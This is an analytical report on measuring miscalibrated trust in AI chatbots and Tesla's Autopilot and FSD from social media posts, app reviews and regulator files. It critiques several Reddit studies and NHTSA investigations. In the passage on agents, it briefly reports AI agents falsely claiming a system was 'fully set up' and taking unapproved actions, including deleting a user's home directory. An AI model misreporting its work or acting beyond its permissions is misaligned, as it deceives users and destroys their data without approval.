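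The cars mostly behaved well. When they did not, the problem often involved signals that human drivers exchange without thinking. In one video, a driver mistook a gap between two self-driving cars at a red light for a polite invitation to merge, but the software was only keeping its usual distance. In another, a Tesla cut off a motorist who had just made way for it. The driver who misread the gap was not using the system and may not have known that software was driving. Such a person has no reason to name the product in a post, so a text search for "Autopilot" would not find the misunderstanding.

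A video's caption can also suggest distrust when the footage suggests overtrust. In 2015, soon after Tesla released Autopilot, owners uploaded videos that blamed the software for close calls, including one titled "Tesla Autopilot tried to kill me!" A classifier that read only this title would record distrust. Crandall (2015) observed in *Human at the Wheel* that the driver was misusing the system in nearly every video. The owners wrote their captions after the scare, but the footage showed what they had been willing to let the car do beforehand. That earlier behaviour is better evidence of overtrust, although it doesn't show whether the driver misunderstood the system's limits or knowingly ignored them.

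Video can show the weather, the road layout and how quickly the driver took over, which written posts often omit. Sometimes the poster adds the software version. In February 2026, Daniel Milligan posted a video to X, complaining that his Tesla had tried to drive him into a lake. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ tried to drive owner into a lake* (2026) gives the version as FSD 14.2.2.4, so Tesla's engineers could in principle try to reproduce the fault. Milligan also tagged the company's head of Autopilot AI, and the post drew more than 1.2 million views. People can find a clip this popular without data mining, so the valuable clips for early warning are those that hardly anyone has watched.

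### How uploaders choose what to show

Every clip Crandall described ended in a close call. An owner who makes 400 uneventful trips and has one near miss will probably upload the near miss, and a viewer who sees only that video doesn't know about the 400 uneventful trips. The share of videos that show a failure therefore can't be used to estimate $a$, the system's actual success rate.

Vice described a group of YouTubers who had early access from Tesla to a pre-release version of FSD and looked for "edge cases", situations that drivers seldom meet. One of them, Galileo Russell, tried the car under the Seattle monorail, whose supports stand in the middle of the road, and was excited by how much the software had improved. Such tests can reveal weaknesses long before ordinary owners encounter them. But the testers expect failures and watch for them, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how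 other owners use the system.

Some clips may be staged. When a video of a driver apparently asleep in a moving Tesla spread, The Truth About Cars' *Is The "Sleeping Tesla Autopilot" Video Fake?* (2016) reported that many people doubted it was real. If the driver was acting, the video isn't evidence of how much that driver trusted Autopilot. It might still persuade other people that sleeping at the wheel is possible, so developers would have reason to monitor the comments.

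### Counting trust and distrust

A few people can hand-code only a small collection of posts, so Pessianzadeh and colleagues tested software on posts their annotators had labelled, then used it to label the rest. They began with 1.9 million posts from 39 Reddit forums, written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2025, and kept the 230,576 that contained a keyword related to generative AI. The best model they tried, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, sorted posts into trust, distrust, both or neither with an overall F1 score of 0.80.

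By this count, 31% of the posts expressed trust, 26% distrust, 1% both and 41% neither. Trust was somewhat more common than distrust through most of the period, and both shifted around major model releases. Personal experience was the main reason for each. Software developers and business leaders expressed more trust than distrust, while the general public expressed more distrust. The labels do not show which of these groups was better calibrated.

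The human labels behind these figures were less certain than the percentages make them appear. Agreement among the annotators was modest (a kappa of 0.42), and on 39% of the posts the researchers kept, only three of the five annotators chose the majority label. When a classifier disagrees with such a label, its answer may be as reasonable as the choices of the two outvoted annotators.

The sample also made the classifier look more accurate than it would be on the full collection. To avoid paying annotators to read thousands of neutral posts, the researchers first ran two other language models over 5,000 posts and used the results to build a sample of about 40% trust, 40% distrust and 20% neither. Neutral posts are much more common in the full collection, and GPT-5.1 mistook 16 of the roughly 74 neutral posts in the test set for trust. If 250 of every 1,000 posts in the full collection expressed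 trust and 500 were neutral, then at the test set's error rates the model would correctly label 200 of the trusting posts but also label 108 neutral posts as trust. Its precision on trust would then be about 65%, not the reported 88%.

A larger problem for detecting miscalibration is that the annotators only had to decide whether a post expressed trust, so they did not have to check whether that trust was well placed. In one post that the researchers print as an example of trust, a student is using ChatGPT to make a cheat sheet of physics units and finds it a hundred times easier to learn that way. If two of the units were wrong, the student's trust would be misplaced and the student might fail the exam, but the post would still be labelled as trust.

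One of the posts labelled as distrust complains that GPT-4 has suddenly become very slow and keeps returning errors. If the service was faulty that day, the poster's trust was well calibrated, and a company that treated the post as undertrust and tried to reassure the poster would be trying to change a true belief.

The post that looks best calibrated is labelled "both". It explains that ChatGPT usually writes coherent answers but can make mistakes, particularly when it lacks context, which is roughly what a sensible user would think. The classifier was worst at recognising posts with this label, and found two of the 13 or so in the test set. A monitor built on these labels would detect people at either end of the scale and miss most of those who say that the tool is good but needs checking.

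Pessianzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that when users say a system "works", they often mean that its answers seem coherent or save time, and that an answer which looks acceptable may contain unnoticed errors. To measure miscalibration with their method, researchers would also need to extract the specific claim in each post, such as "it gets physics units right", and test it on the model the poster was using.

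### From 5.7 million posts to 47 kinds of harm

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, looked for harm instead of attitude in Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. Rowe, of the University of Edinburgh, did the work as a student researcher at Google, where the other four authors work. The study used a small Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, for nearly all the reading, and the whole analysis cost about $3,500 in computing.

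To choose which forums to read, the team hand-labelled 124 posts and used them to write a prompt for the model to classify whether a post described a harm from AI. They ran the prompt on a sample of posts from all active Reddit forums in May and June 2026, and chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of such posts. After labelling another 310 posts and refining the prompt, they applied it to 5,754,505 posts from the full 18 months. The model flagged 574,761 of them, or about 10%.

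The model then recorded six features of each flagged post, including who was affected and how serious the poster seemed to think the harm was, and wrote a two- or three-sentence summary. Two researchers checked 100 of the summaries and judged 93% to be factual and 96% to include the main harm.

Next, the model reduced the summaries to 1.6 million short concepts, such as "API token leaks" and "sycophancy and excessive agreement". It merged these in batches of 200, removing duplicates and different wordings of the same idea. After two rounds, about 43,000 remained. The researchers ranked them by the number of posts behind each, gave the top 20,000 to the model in a single prompt, and told it to arrange them into a two-level taxonomy. The model produced 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

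Finally, the model assigned each post to every category that fit. Two researchers checked 129 of these labels on 60 posts and judged 89% correct. They had agreed with each other only 72% of the time before discussing their differences.

This procedure works well for surveying common complaints. Rowe and colleagues compared their resulting taxonomy with an expert taxonomy of 24 AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their taxonomy fully covered 13 of the risks and partly covered eight. It also included harms the experts had not listed, such as grief over a discontinued AI companion and the extra work for employees when managers adopt AI too soon.

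The ranking step is a weakness for early warning because it discards the 23,000 or so concepts with the fewest posts, and a new misunderstanding will be among the rarest concepts when it first appears. The comparison with the MIT taxonomy shows this happening. The researchers' collection contained posts on the risks missing from their own taxonomy, but too few to form a category.

The choice of forums also favours those where AI complaints were increasing. It would exclude a forum that was full of complaints in early 2025 but quiet by May 2026, and include one that filled up in spring 2026. Some of the rise in AI-harm posts over the 18 months may therefore come from the selection. The team focused on categories that grew faster than the whole collection, which removes part of this effect but not the influence of forums devoted to a recently launched product.

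The most important omission comes from the first prompt, which asks for posts about negative concerns or outcomes. People who trust a system too much are often content with it until it fails, so a search for harm will usually find them only afterwards. The filter would probably miss a commuter who boasts of clearing an inbox while the car drives, or a user who is delighted with a chatbot's legal advice and has not yet learned that it was wrong. The team also excluded comments and any post under 50 words, which removes most short questions such as "May I look at my phone while it steers?"

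### How many posts the filter missed

Rowe and colleagues report a recall of 0.97 for the filter, which would mean that it missed only 3% of the relevant posts. They calculated this from 100 posts that two researchers had checked, 50 that the model had flagged and 50 that it had not. Thirty-five of the flagged posts and one of the unflagged posts described an AI harm, so the filter had caught 35 of the 36 relevant posts in the sample.

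That figure is correct for the sample but not for the collection, because the model left nine posts unflagged for each one it flagged. Each flagged post in the sample stands for about 11,500 posts, and each unflagged one for about 103,600. The single miss therefore represents roughly 103,600 missed posts:

| | Posts in the collection | Share describing an AI harm, from the sample | Estimated number describing an AI harm |
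|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 574,761 | 35 of 50 (70%) | 402,333 |
| Not flagged | 5,179,744 | 1 of 50 (2%) | 103,595 |

$$\text{recall} = \frac{402{,}333}{402{,}333 + 103{,}595} \approx 0.80$$

On this estimate, the filter missed about one relevant post in five. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single harm post found in a sample of 50 unflagged posts. If the true share of harm posts among unflagged posts was 2%, the sample could easily have contained none, which would have given a recall of 100%, or two, which would have given 66%. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 0.05% to 10.7%. If precision stays at 70%, recall could be anywhere from 42% to 99%.

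Checking more of the unflagged posts would narrow this range with little extra work. If the researchers had read 1,000 of them and found 20 misses, the estimate would still be 80%, but the interval would shrink to between 72% and 86%. Anyone who builds a monitor should therefore put most of the checking effort into unflagged posts.

A recall of 80% would be good enough for many purposes. If the missed posts resemble the flagged ones, the filter will still show which complaints are common. But they may differ, for example because users describe a new kind of problem in words the prompt did not cover. The checked sample contained only one missed post, too few to show whether this happened.

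### The categories closest to miscalibrated trust

Of the flagged posts, 45% were classified as user frustration, much of it routine complaint. A few smaller subcategories relate more closely to miscalibrated trust, and a post could belong to several of them.

| Subcategory in Rowe and colleagues' taxonomy | Posts | What it covers | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual hallucinations | 28,238 | Invented facts, sources and events | Whether the poster had believed them |
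| Addiction, dependency and over-reliance | 19,100 | Compulsive use and emotional attachment | Whether the user acted on wrong output |
| Misleading capabilities and vendor hype | 12,017 | Exaggerated claims about what AI can do | What the people accused of believing them really think |
| Tool-calling and execution errors | 10,427 | Software actions that fail, sometimes silently | How many users never noticed |

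The names can mislead, because over-reliance in experiments on AI advice means accepting wrong answers, while the subcategory in the table is defined by compulsive use and attachment. The subcategory would include someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day but believes nothing it says, and exclude an accountant who pastes one wrong figure from a chatbot into a tax return.

Posts about hype made up a growing share of the collection over the 18 months. Many came from employees who said their managers trusted AI too much. One wrote that "they don't understand the limits of the technology at the moment". This is second-hand evidence, and the employee may have reasons to criticize a tool that threatens their job. The manager may also be right about what a newer model can do. Still, managers who overrate a tool can impose it on hundreds of people, and they are unlikely to post about their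 own mistake, so their staff's posts may be the only public evidence of it.

The clearest cases involve agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. Rowe and colleagues found posts in which an agent had failed at a task while confidently reporting success. In one, the agent repeatedly reported that a system was "fully set up", but when the user tested it, the backend did not exist. The post gives an analyst nearly everything needed, including what the agent reported, what the user believed and what the test showed. However, such a post exists only because the user ran a test, and an unknown number of users who didn't may still believe that their systems work.

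In a separate subcategory of 8,933 posts, agents took actions that nobody had approved. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. The user had given the agent enough access to do this, which suggests overtrust, but they may instead have accepted a small known risk and been unlucky. Asking the user what they had thought the agent could delete would help distinguish between these explanations.

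### New models and withdrawn ones

A release suddenly changes what an AI system can do, so it is a natural time to check whether users' expectations still match its performance. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI chatbots, written between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to identify which products each post mentioned, whether the post was positive, negative or neutral about them, and which of 236 recurring ideas it contained. They then compared equal periods before and after each release.

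The largest change in the share of posts about any one idea came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, when posts about an "Expectation Gap" rose by 19.4 percentage points. The researchers read a sample of these posts and found users asking why they couldn't yet use the real-time voice conversation and video that OpenAI had demonstrated at the launch. Despite the label, the rise was therefore not a measure of $e - a$, the difference between the expected and actual success rates. These users may have been right about what the model could do and wrong only about when they would get it, in which case a release date would have helped them and a warning that the model makes mistakes would not.

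After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points, the worst result in the study. The number of posts that mentioned only DeepSeek's models also rose, from 119 to 2,253, and many of the new posters were complaining that they could not get access because demand had overwhelmed the service. The mood of posts can therefore change because different people are posting, even if the earlier posters have not changed their minds.

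Some of the rises and falls may also reflect how the posts were divided for analysis. To save computing time, Rahimzadeh and colleagues split the posts into 365 batches, drew up a list of ideas from each, and scored each post only against its own batch's list. If an idea was missing from that list, no post in the batch could count towards it, even one that expressed it plainly. This problem matters most for ideas that seem to first appear after a release, because a developer would be most inclined to treat those as new.

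There is stronger evidence for the reaction to GPT-5, because several studies found it independently. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it initially withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5. Users complained that the company had forced the change on them, that the new model performed worse, and that their writing and coding routines no longer worked. The complaints eased after GPT-5.1, but enthusiasm did not fully return. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also cite a study by Lai of about 1,500 posts on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, which found that people were angry because they had depended on the old model for their work and had become attached to it.

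Rowe and colleagues counted 8,477 posts about grief for a discontinued or altered AI companion, about 1.5% of the flagged posts. The weekly count rose sharply in August 2025 and again in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good after briefly restoring it. Smaller rises followed when Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and phased out older models the following spring. Some posters wrote as though someone had died. Others rejected any talk of friendship and said they missed a tone that had suited them and wanted the right to choose it.

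A person can mourn something they always knew would end, so grief alone doesn't show miscalibrated trust. But many of these users seem to have expected the model to be more permanent than it was, and had arranged their work or emotional lives around it even though OpenAI could withdraw it at any time. That expectation existed before August 2025, but it would have appeared then in affectionate posts about a helpful companion, which a filter for harm is designed to exclude. To see the risk in advance, an analyst would have had to read contented users' posts and compare them with OpenAI's plans for the model.

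App store reviews might make some of this easier, because each is attached to one named app and has a star rating and a date. Rahimzadeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Alabduljabbar that used such reviews to evaluate the usability of generative AI apps. Usability, too, is related to miscalibrated trust but distinct from it. A reviewer who writes "gave me a wrong dosage" is reporting false output, but a coder would still have to establish whether the reviewer had believed the answer or acted on it, which would show overtrust, or had spotted the error at once, which would not.

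### Does detection shrink from months to days?

Rowe and colleagues conclude that their method cuts the time needed to detect harm "from months to days". Their main evidence is that grief over withdrawn models appeared in the posts within days of each change, whereas expert groups take months or years to revise a taxonomy of risks.

Users posted quickly, but the researchers did not detect the harm that quickly. They ran the analysis in August 2026, a year after the first peak in posts, and explained the peaks by matching them to events that were already public. OpenAI had already responded to the backlash in 2025 by restoring GPT-4o, so the analysis gave no advance warning in that case. The rise in posts about agents in early 2026 is also weak evidence of early detection, because it followed the release of new agent products whose privacy and security risks were, as the researchers say, already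 widely recognised. Their method has clearly shortened the work of sorting complaints into categories once somebody decides to look.

A fair test would be a backtest like those in drug safety. The researchers would have to choose the forums using only posts from before the test period, check for alerts week by week, and count the false alerts. With 47 subcategories checked over 78 weeks, a rule would have 3,666 chances to raise an alert, so one that misfires 1% of the time would produce about 37 false alerts. One true alert among them might still be worth having if the harm was serious and each alert took an hour to check.

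Such a test would also have to separate fears of harm from harm that has happened. Rowe and colleagues counted a hypothetical harm if the post expressed real distress about it, and 40,959 of the flagged posts concern anxiety about AI, including fears of losing a job and of wider catastrophe. They leave open whether users' anxieties reliably come before actual harm, and list the question as future work.

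## Driver assistance: what was public before investigators acted

Tesla's driver-assistance systems allow an unusually direct comparison between public posts and official action, because the dates of owners' videos are known and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, publishes when it opened each investigation and what prompted it. The comparison shows how long a problem was visible before officials acted. It reveals little about false alarms, since people pay attention to Autopilot's early videos mainly because of the deaths that followed.

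### Autopilot from the first videos to the recall

Tesla enabled Autopilot on 14 October 2015 through a software update to Model S cars already on the road. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that steers to keep the car in its lane and uses cruise control to follow the vehicle in front.

MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla’s Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015) reported that within a week, owners had posted YouTube videos of themselves testing Autopilot with their hands off the wheel on highways, country lanes and suburban streets. One driver admitted ignoring warnings until the car swerved across the double yellow line towards an oncoming vehicle. He wrote that only a quick pull on the wheel had prevented "a devastating head-on collision".

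Tesla said it had told drivers what to do. A spokesperson said the company was "very clear" that it was building features to assist the driver, and pointed to the release notes, the owner's manual and emails to customers. In a statement printed by Fortune (2015), Tesla said it expected drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but added that over time they would not need to. Alain Kornhauser, who directed Princeton University's transportation program, told MIT Technology Review that Tesla might have "hyped Autopilot a little bit too much". He thought drivers could not necessarily tell when the car was entering a situation it could not handle.

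Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had seen the videos by early November. He called them "fairly crazy" and "not good", and promised "additional constraints" on when drivers could use Autopilot (Crowe, 2015, *Elon Musk*). Days later, *Tesla Autopilot Tested on Highway with Driver in Back Seat* (Crowe, 2015) covered a video with nobody in the driver's seat. In January 2016, according to *Tesla Puts Curbs on Hands-Free Cars* (Fortune, 2016), Tesla stopped Autopilot from exceeding the speed limit by more than five miles per hour on residential roads and roads without a central divider.

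| Date | Event | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| By 21 October 2015 | Owners' hands-off videos are on YouTube | 1 week |
| By 4 November 2015 | Musk promises new constraints because of the videos | 3 weeks |
| 10 January 2016 | Tesla announces limits on Autopilot's speed on some roads | 3 months |
| 13 August 2021 | NHTSA opens an investigation | 5 years 10 months |
| 12 December 2023 | Tesla files a recall | 8 years 2 months |
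| 25 April 2024 | NHTSA closes the investigation | 8 years 6 months |

Videos of empty driver's seats drew far larger audiences in 2021. The South China Morning Post's *‘Idiots will be idiots’* describes a TikTok clip of three young men dancing in their seats, with beers nearby, while their Tesla travelled at 65 miles per hour with nobody behind the wheel. The clip had nearly two million likes and 105,000 shares. Tesla said on its website at the time that its driver assistance was for "a fully attentive driver" with hands on the wheel.

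NHTSA opened its investigation that August, according to Teslarati. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the agency attributes the original investigation to crashes involving first responders, so the videos were not the reason. In June 2022, it widened the investigation to examine how Autopilot's design affected drivers' supervision.

Tesla filed the recall, which covered 2,031,220 cars, after several discussions with NHTSA. The remedy was a software update. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards* lists its main measures, including more prominent warnings, extra checks when drivers used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla said it disagreed with the agency's analysis, but NHTSA quotes the company's filing as conceding that the system's controls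 "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) showed that 98.8% of the cars had received the update by January 2026. It is less clear whether the update worked. NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry into the remedy on the day it closed the investigation, and PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported at least 20 crashes involving updated cars. That number cannot show that the update failed, because some crashes would happen even with a good remedy and nobody outside Tesla knows how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot.

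### What the crashes showed about drivers

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

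For the 109 frontal collisions with enough data, the investigators then estimated how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these collisions, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those 59. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 145 metres in five seconds. Yet among the 135 incidents in which NHTSA could reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

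NHTSA concluded in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) that Tesla had combined weak monitoring of drivers with a system that required very little of them, producing "a critical safety gap between drivers' expectations" and what the system could do. It also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to overtrust the system, whereas other carmakers tended to use words such as "assist" or "sense".

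That conclusion is about miscalibrated trust, but most of the evidence behind it is about attention. Crash logs, vehicle tests and comparisons with other carmakers show what drivers did and what the design encouraged, but not what any one driver believed. Most of the owners Nordhoff and Hagenzieker interviewed knew they had to supervise Autopilot, and some misused it anyway. A driver can also know the rule and still expect, after a thousand miles without incident, that nothing will go wrong in the next ten seconds. I would treat NHTSA's "expectations" as a reasonable inference from behaviour, not a measurement of $e$.

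One group of crashes does point to a specific false belief, that the car is still steering. In 111 cases, the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering without meaning to, usually by nudging the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. The car then drifted out of its lane. NHTSA examined 55 of these cases in detail, and in 43 the crash came less than five seconds after the steering switched off. The belief lasts only seconds, so the driver has no time to post about it. Drivers who narrowly avoid such a crash could still post something like "it just stopped steering for no reason", which an analyst might easily file as a complaint about quality.

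### What the early videos could have supported

Within days of Autopilot's release in 2015, several owners had filmed themselves doing what Tesla told them not to do, and some had nearly crashed. Their videos were enough to justify an investigation, which is the only requirement for a signal. Reporters found the videos without any data mining.

The early videos were not strong enough evidence to justify a recall. Musk said 40,000 Teslas had Autopilot, so even 20 alarming videos would have come from one car in 2,000, and owners who kept their hands on the wheel had nothing worth filming. It was also unclear what the drivers believed. Digital Trends noted that the drivers in two of the videos had let go of the wheel but stayed alert and took back control before any crash. One of them thought the car had lost track of the vehicle it was following and tried to follow an oncoming one instead.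 That driver may have understood the system better than most owners, or may have worked out the explanation only after the scare.

The sensible next step would have been to find out how common the behaviour was. A company can learn from a handful of videos which behaviour to measure, then use data from its cars to find out how many drivers let go of the wheel, for how long, and on which roads. Tesla might have found that the YouTube drivers were a tiny minority, but it might also have learned, years before the recall, that its warnings were not keeping drivers attentive.

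Tesla instead quickly limited Autopilot's speed on certain roads. This covered some of the places where the videos had shown trouble, but drivers could still stop paying attention elsewhere. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

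The gap of almost six years between the videos and the investigation therefore overstates what better monitoring of posts would have gained, because most of the delay came after people had noticed the problem. Tesla's chief executive knew about the behaviour within three weeks. *Tesla Submits Partial Response In NHTSA Probe But It's Confidential* (Mihalascu, 2021) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that investigates accidents, made safety recommendations to Tesla in 2017 and was still criticising the company in 2021 for not complying with them.

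The 2021 videos of cars with empty driver's seats were a worse guide to the danger, despite their enormous audience. In the crashes that NHTSA analysed, ordinary drivers had stopped watching the road but had still met Tesla's criteria for engagement, as the car measured them before the recall. Videos of inattentive drivers attract few likes, so a monitor that ranked videos by popularity would have directed investigators away from the more common danger.

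### Phantom braking: many complaints and no crashes

In the same years, NHTSA investigated phantom braking, which it learned about from customers. Owners can report such problems to the agency through a Vehicle Owner Questionnaire. These formal complaints are closer to the spontaneous reports used in drug safety than to social media posts.

According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the trend in complaints began in November 2021. The agency had 99 complaints by the end of that year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened the inquiry. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

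NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, more than four years later, without requiring any action from Tesla. The file listed no crashes or injuries. The agency cited the low demonstrated hazard, but added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

NHTSA also observed that complaints had coincided with public events, including an earlier recall, media coverage and the opening of the inquiry. This looks like stimulated reporting, in which publicity prompts people to complain. NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints by the time it closed the file, nearly three quarters of them after the inquiry opened. If it had treated those later complaints as fresh confirmation, it would partly have been counting responses to its own announcement.

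Publicity is unlikely to explain everything. Tesla's complaint and field data partly matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. In February and March 2022, Tesla also released software updates aimed at the braking. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may have worked, news coverage may have faded, or owners may have grown used to the braking and stopped reporting it. Complaint counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Tesla's own logs might, because news coverage doesn't affect how often a car brakes.

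Social media posts are probably more vulnerable to this problem. An owner who files a form has to identify the car and describe an incident, whereas anyone can reply "mine does this too" under a popular post. The phantom-braking file can't be used to test this, because NHTSA did not count posts.

Tesla had received 25,731 reports, about 22 times as many as the regulator. The complaints in a developer's own support system may be a much larger source than anything its users publish.

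### Where later investigations came from

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) cites owners' complaints, media reports and crash reports that carmakers must file under a federal order. In most of the 58 incidents, cars ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Fourteen of the incidents were crashes, which injured 23 people. Several incidents occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there.

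NHTSA does not list social media posts among its sources, although a media report can begin with one. The agency is partly concerned about supervision, because even a driver who is watching may not have time to stop a car that moves into the wrong lane without warning. Such a driver's trust may be well calibrated. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) shows that complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by December. The inquiry was public by then, so publicity may again explain part of the rise.

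In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into FSD in fog, glare and airborne dust after reports of four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. It extended the investigation in March 2026 to about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either failed to detect that its cameras' view was degraded or warned the driver only immediately before impact.

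The files count the reports from each source, so the four investigations can be compared.

| NHTSA investigation | What prompted it | Owners' complaints to NHTSA | Crashes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and driver attention | Crashes involving first responders | 12 | 467 | 14 |
| Phantom braking | Owners' complaints | 1,182 | 0 | 0 |
| FSD in poor visibility | Crash reports | 0 | 9 | 1 |
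| FSD traffic violations, at opening | Complaints, crash reports and media reports | 44 | 14 | 0 |

Owners complained most about phantom braking, which hurt nobody, and hardly at all about trusting Autopilot too much, a problem that killed 14 people. Part of the difference arises because NHTSA's Autopilot and poor-visibility files cover only crashes and leave out complaints about anything less serious. But part of it is probably real. Phantom braking startles drivers, so they complain. Drivers who trust Autopilot too much have nothing to complain about until they crash, like the contented users whom a filter for harm misses. After a crash, they may be dead, injured or unwilling to admit that they looked away.

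Data from a company's own cars may not fill this gap. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation found that Tesla was unaware of some crashes involving the system, including severe ones. Tesla could receive crash data only if the car had a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna, and it largely received data only when airbags or similar devices had fired. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes reported to US police. In the poor-visibility investigation, Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes these limits may have led to under-reporting. So when posts describe a kind of crash that does not appear in the developer's records, the records may be wrong.

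A company's records are also hard to search. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gives Tesla's reasons for needing more time in the traffic-violation inquiry. Tesla had searched for words that customers might use to describe a violation, but the search had low precision and returned many unrelated items. The company still had 8,313 records to read by hand, at about 300 a day. A language model like the one Rowe and colleagues used could have helped Tesla decide which records to read first, but a company answering a regulator can't rely on a filter that misses some of the relevant ones.

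### A response within a day

Public videos can get a regulator's attention within a day. On Sunday 22 June 2025, Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, mostly for invited investors, analysts and influencers. Passengers posted videos the same day. One showed the car entering a lane meant for oncoming traffic and then crossing a double yellow line. In another, a car braked hard after passing parked police vehicles that were not in its way. *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that these and similar videos led NHTSA to contact Tesla the next day.

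This is the clearest case here of posts prompting official action, but the posts were about faulty driving rather than misplaced trust. An employee in the front seat, not the passengers, was responsible for monitoring safety. A viewer could see the error in the video without knowing what anyone had expected of the car. Misplaced trust is harder to recognise, because a video of someone relaxing while a car drives well looks like a success.

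The outcome of NHTSA's contact is not public. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reports that the agency wrote again on 1 July to ask, among other things, how many vehicles Tesla was operating. Tesla answered in meetings and asked for confidentiality, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that no public version of the response exists.

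### Tesla's own posts and the July 2026 letter

NHTSA has paid closer attention to Tesla's own posts than to its customers' posts. *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* (Krisher, 2024) describes a May 2024 email in which NHTSA official Gregory Magno cited seven posts or reposts by Tesla on X that suggested cars using FSD could drive themselves. Tesla had recently told the agency that its manual, its display and a YouTube video instructed drivers to stay vigilant. Magno replied that the posts conflicted with those instructions and might lead drivers to see FSD as a "chauffeur or robotaxi".

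In 2025, the director of NHTSA's defects office raised concerns that a new function might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD and over-rely on it (Topka, 2025). Topka linked this to a public statement on 8 August 2025, in which Tesla or its representatives said an update would reduce the need for driver attention.

NHTSA went much further on 2 July 2026, in its poor-visibility investigation. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) listed ten posts from Tesla's account on X, four from Musk's and one passage from Tesla's website. For each of these 15 public examples, Tesla had to state whether it matched what the system was designed to do and what the system had done in tests or on the road, whether it implied more capability than the system had, and whether Tesla had taken or planned steps to clarify it.

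In one example, a user who had been on the phone "for an extended period of time" while using FSD version 14.2.1 asked whether texting while driving was now allowed. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

The user's post is about as informative as a short post can be, because it names the software version, describes what the driver did and shows doubt about the rules. Musk's reply may have changed what everyone who read it believed was safe, but it doesn't show what any driver believed beforehand. Analysts should therefore count users' posts as possible evidence of overtrust and company posts as a possible cause of it. To show that the reply did cause overtrust, they would need further evidence, such as users citing it as permission or cabin-camera data showing more phone use afterwards.

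A second exchange on the list shows how a company's claims can distort the standard it judges users by. Someone posted a video and wrote that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Musk answered that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA is investigating nine crashes in such conditions, so the evidence so far suggests the user was closer to the truth. A monitor that set $a$, the actual success rate, from the company's public claims would have recorded this user as undertrusting the car.

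Musk's attitude to such videos seems to have changed. In 2015, he said that hands-off videos were "not good". The 2026 list includes a Musk post with a video that begins "This is so cool". In the video, a driver makes espresso while FSD is engaged, leans the seat back until the wheel is out of reach and talks about taking a nap. An owner who copies this behaviour may be misusing the car, but is not really ignoring the company's public message.

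Tesla still formally describes FSD as a driver-assistance system that requires active supervision. NHTSA notes in its letter that Tesla states this on its website in a smaller-print footnote below the claim that FSD "Drives for You".

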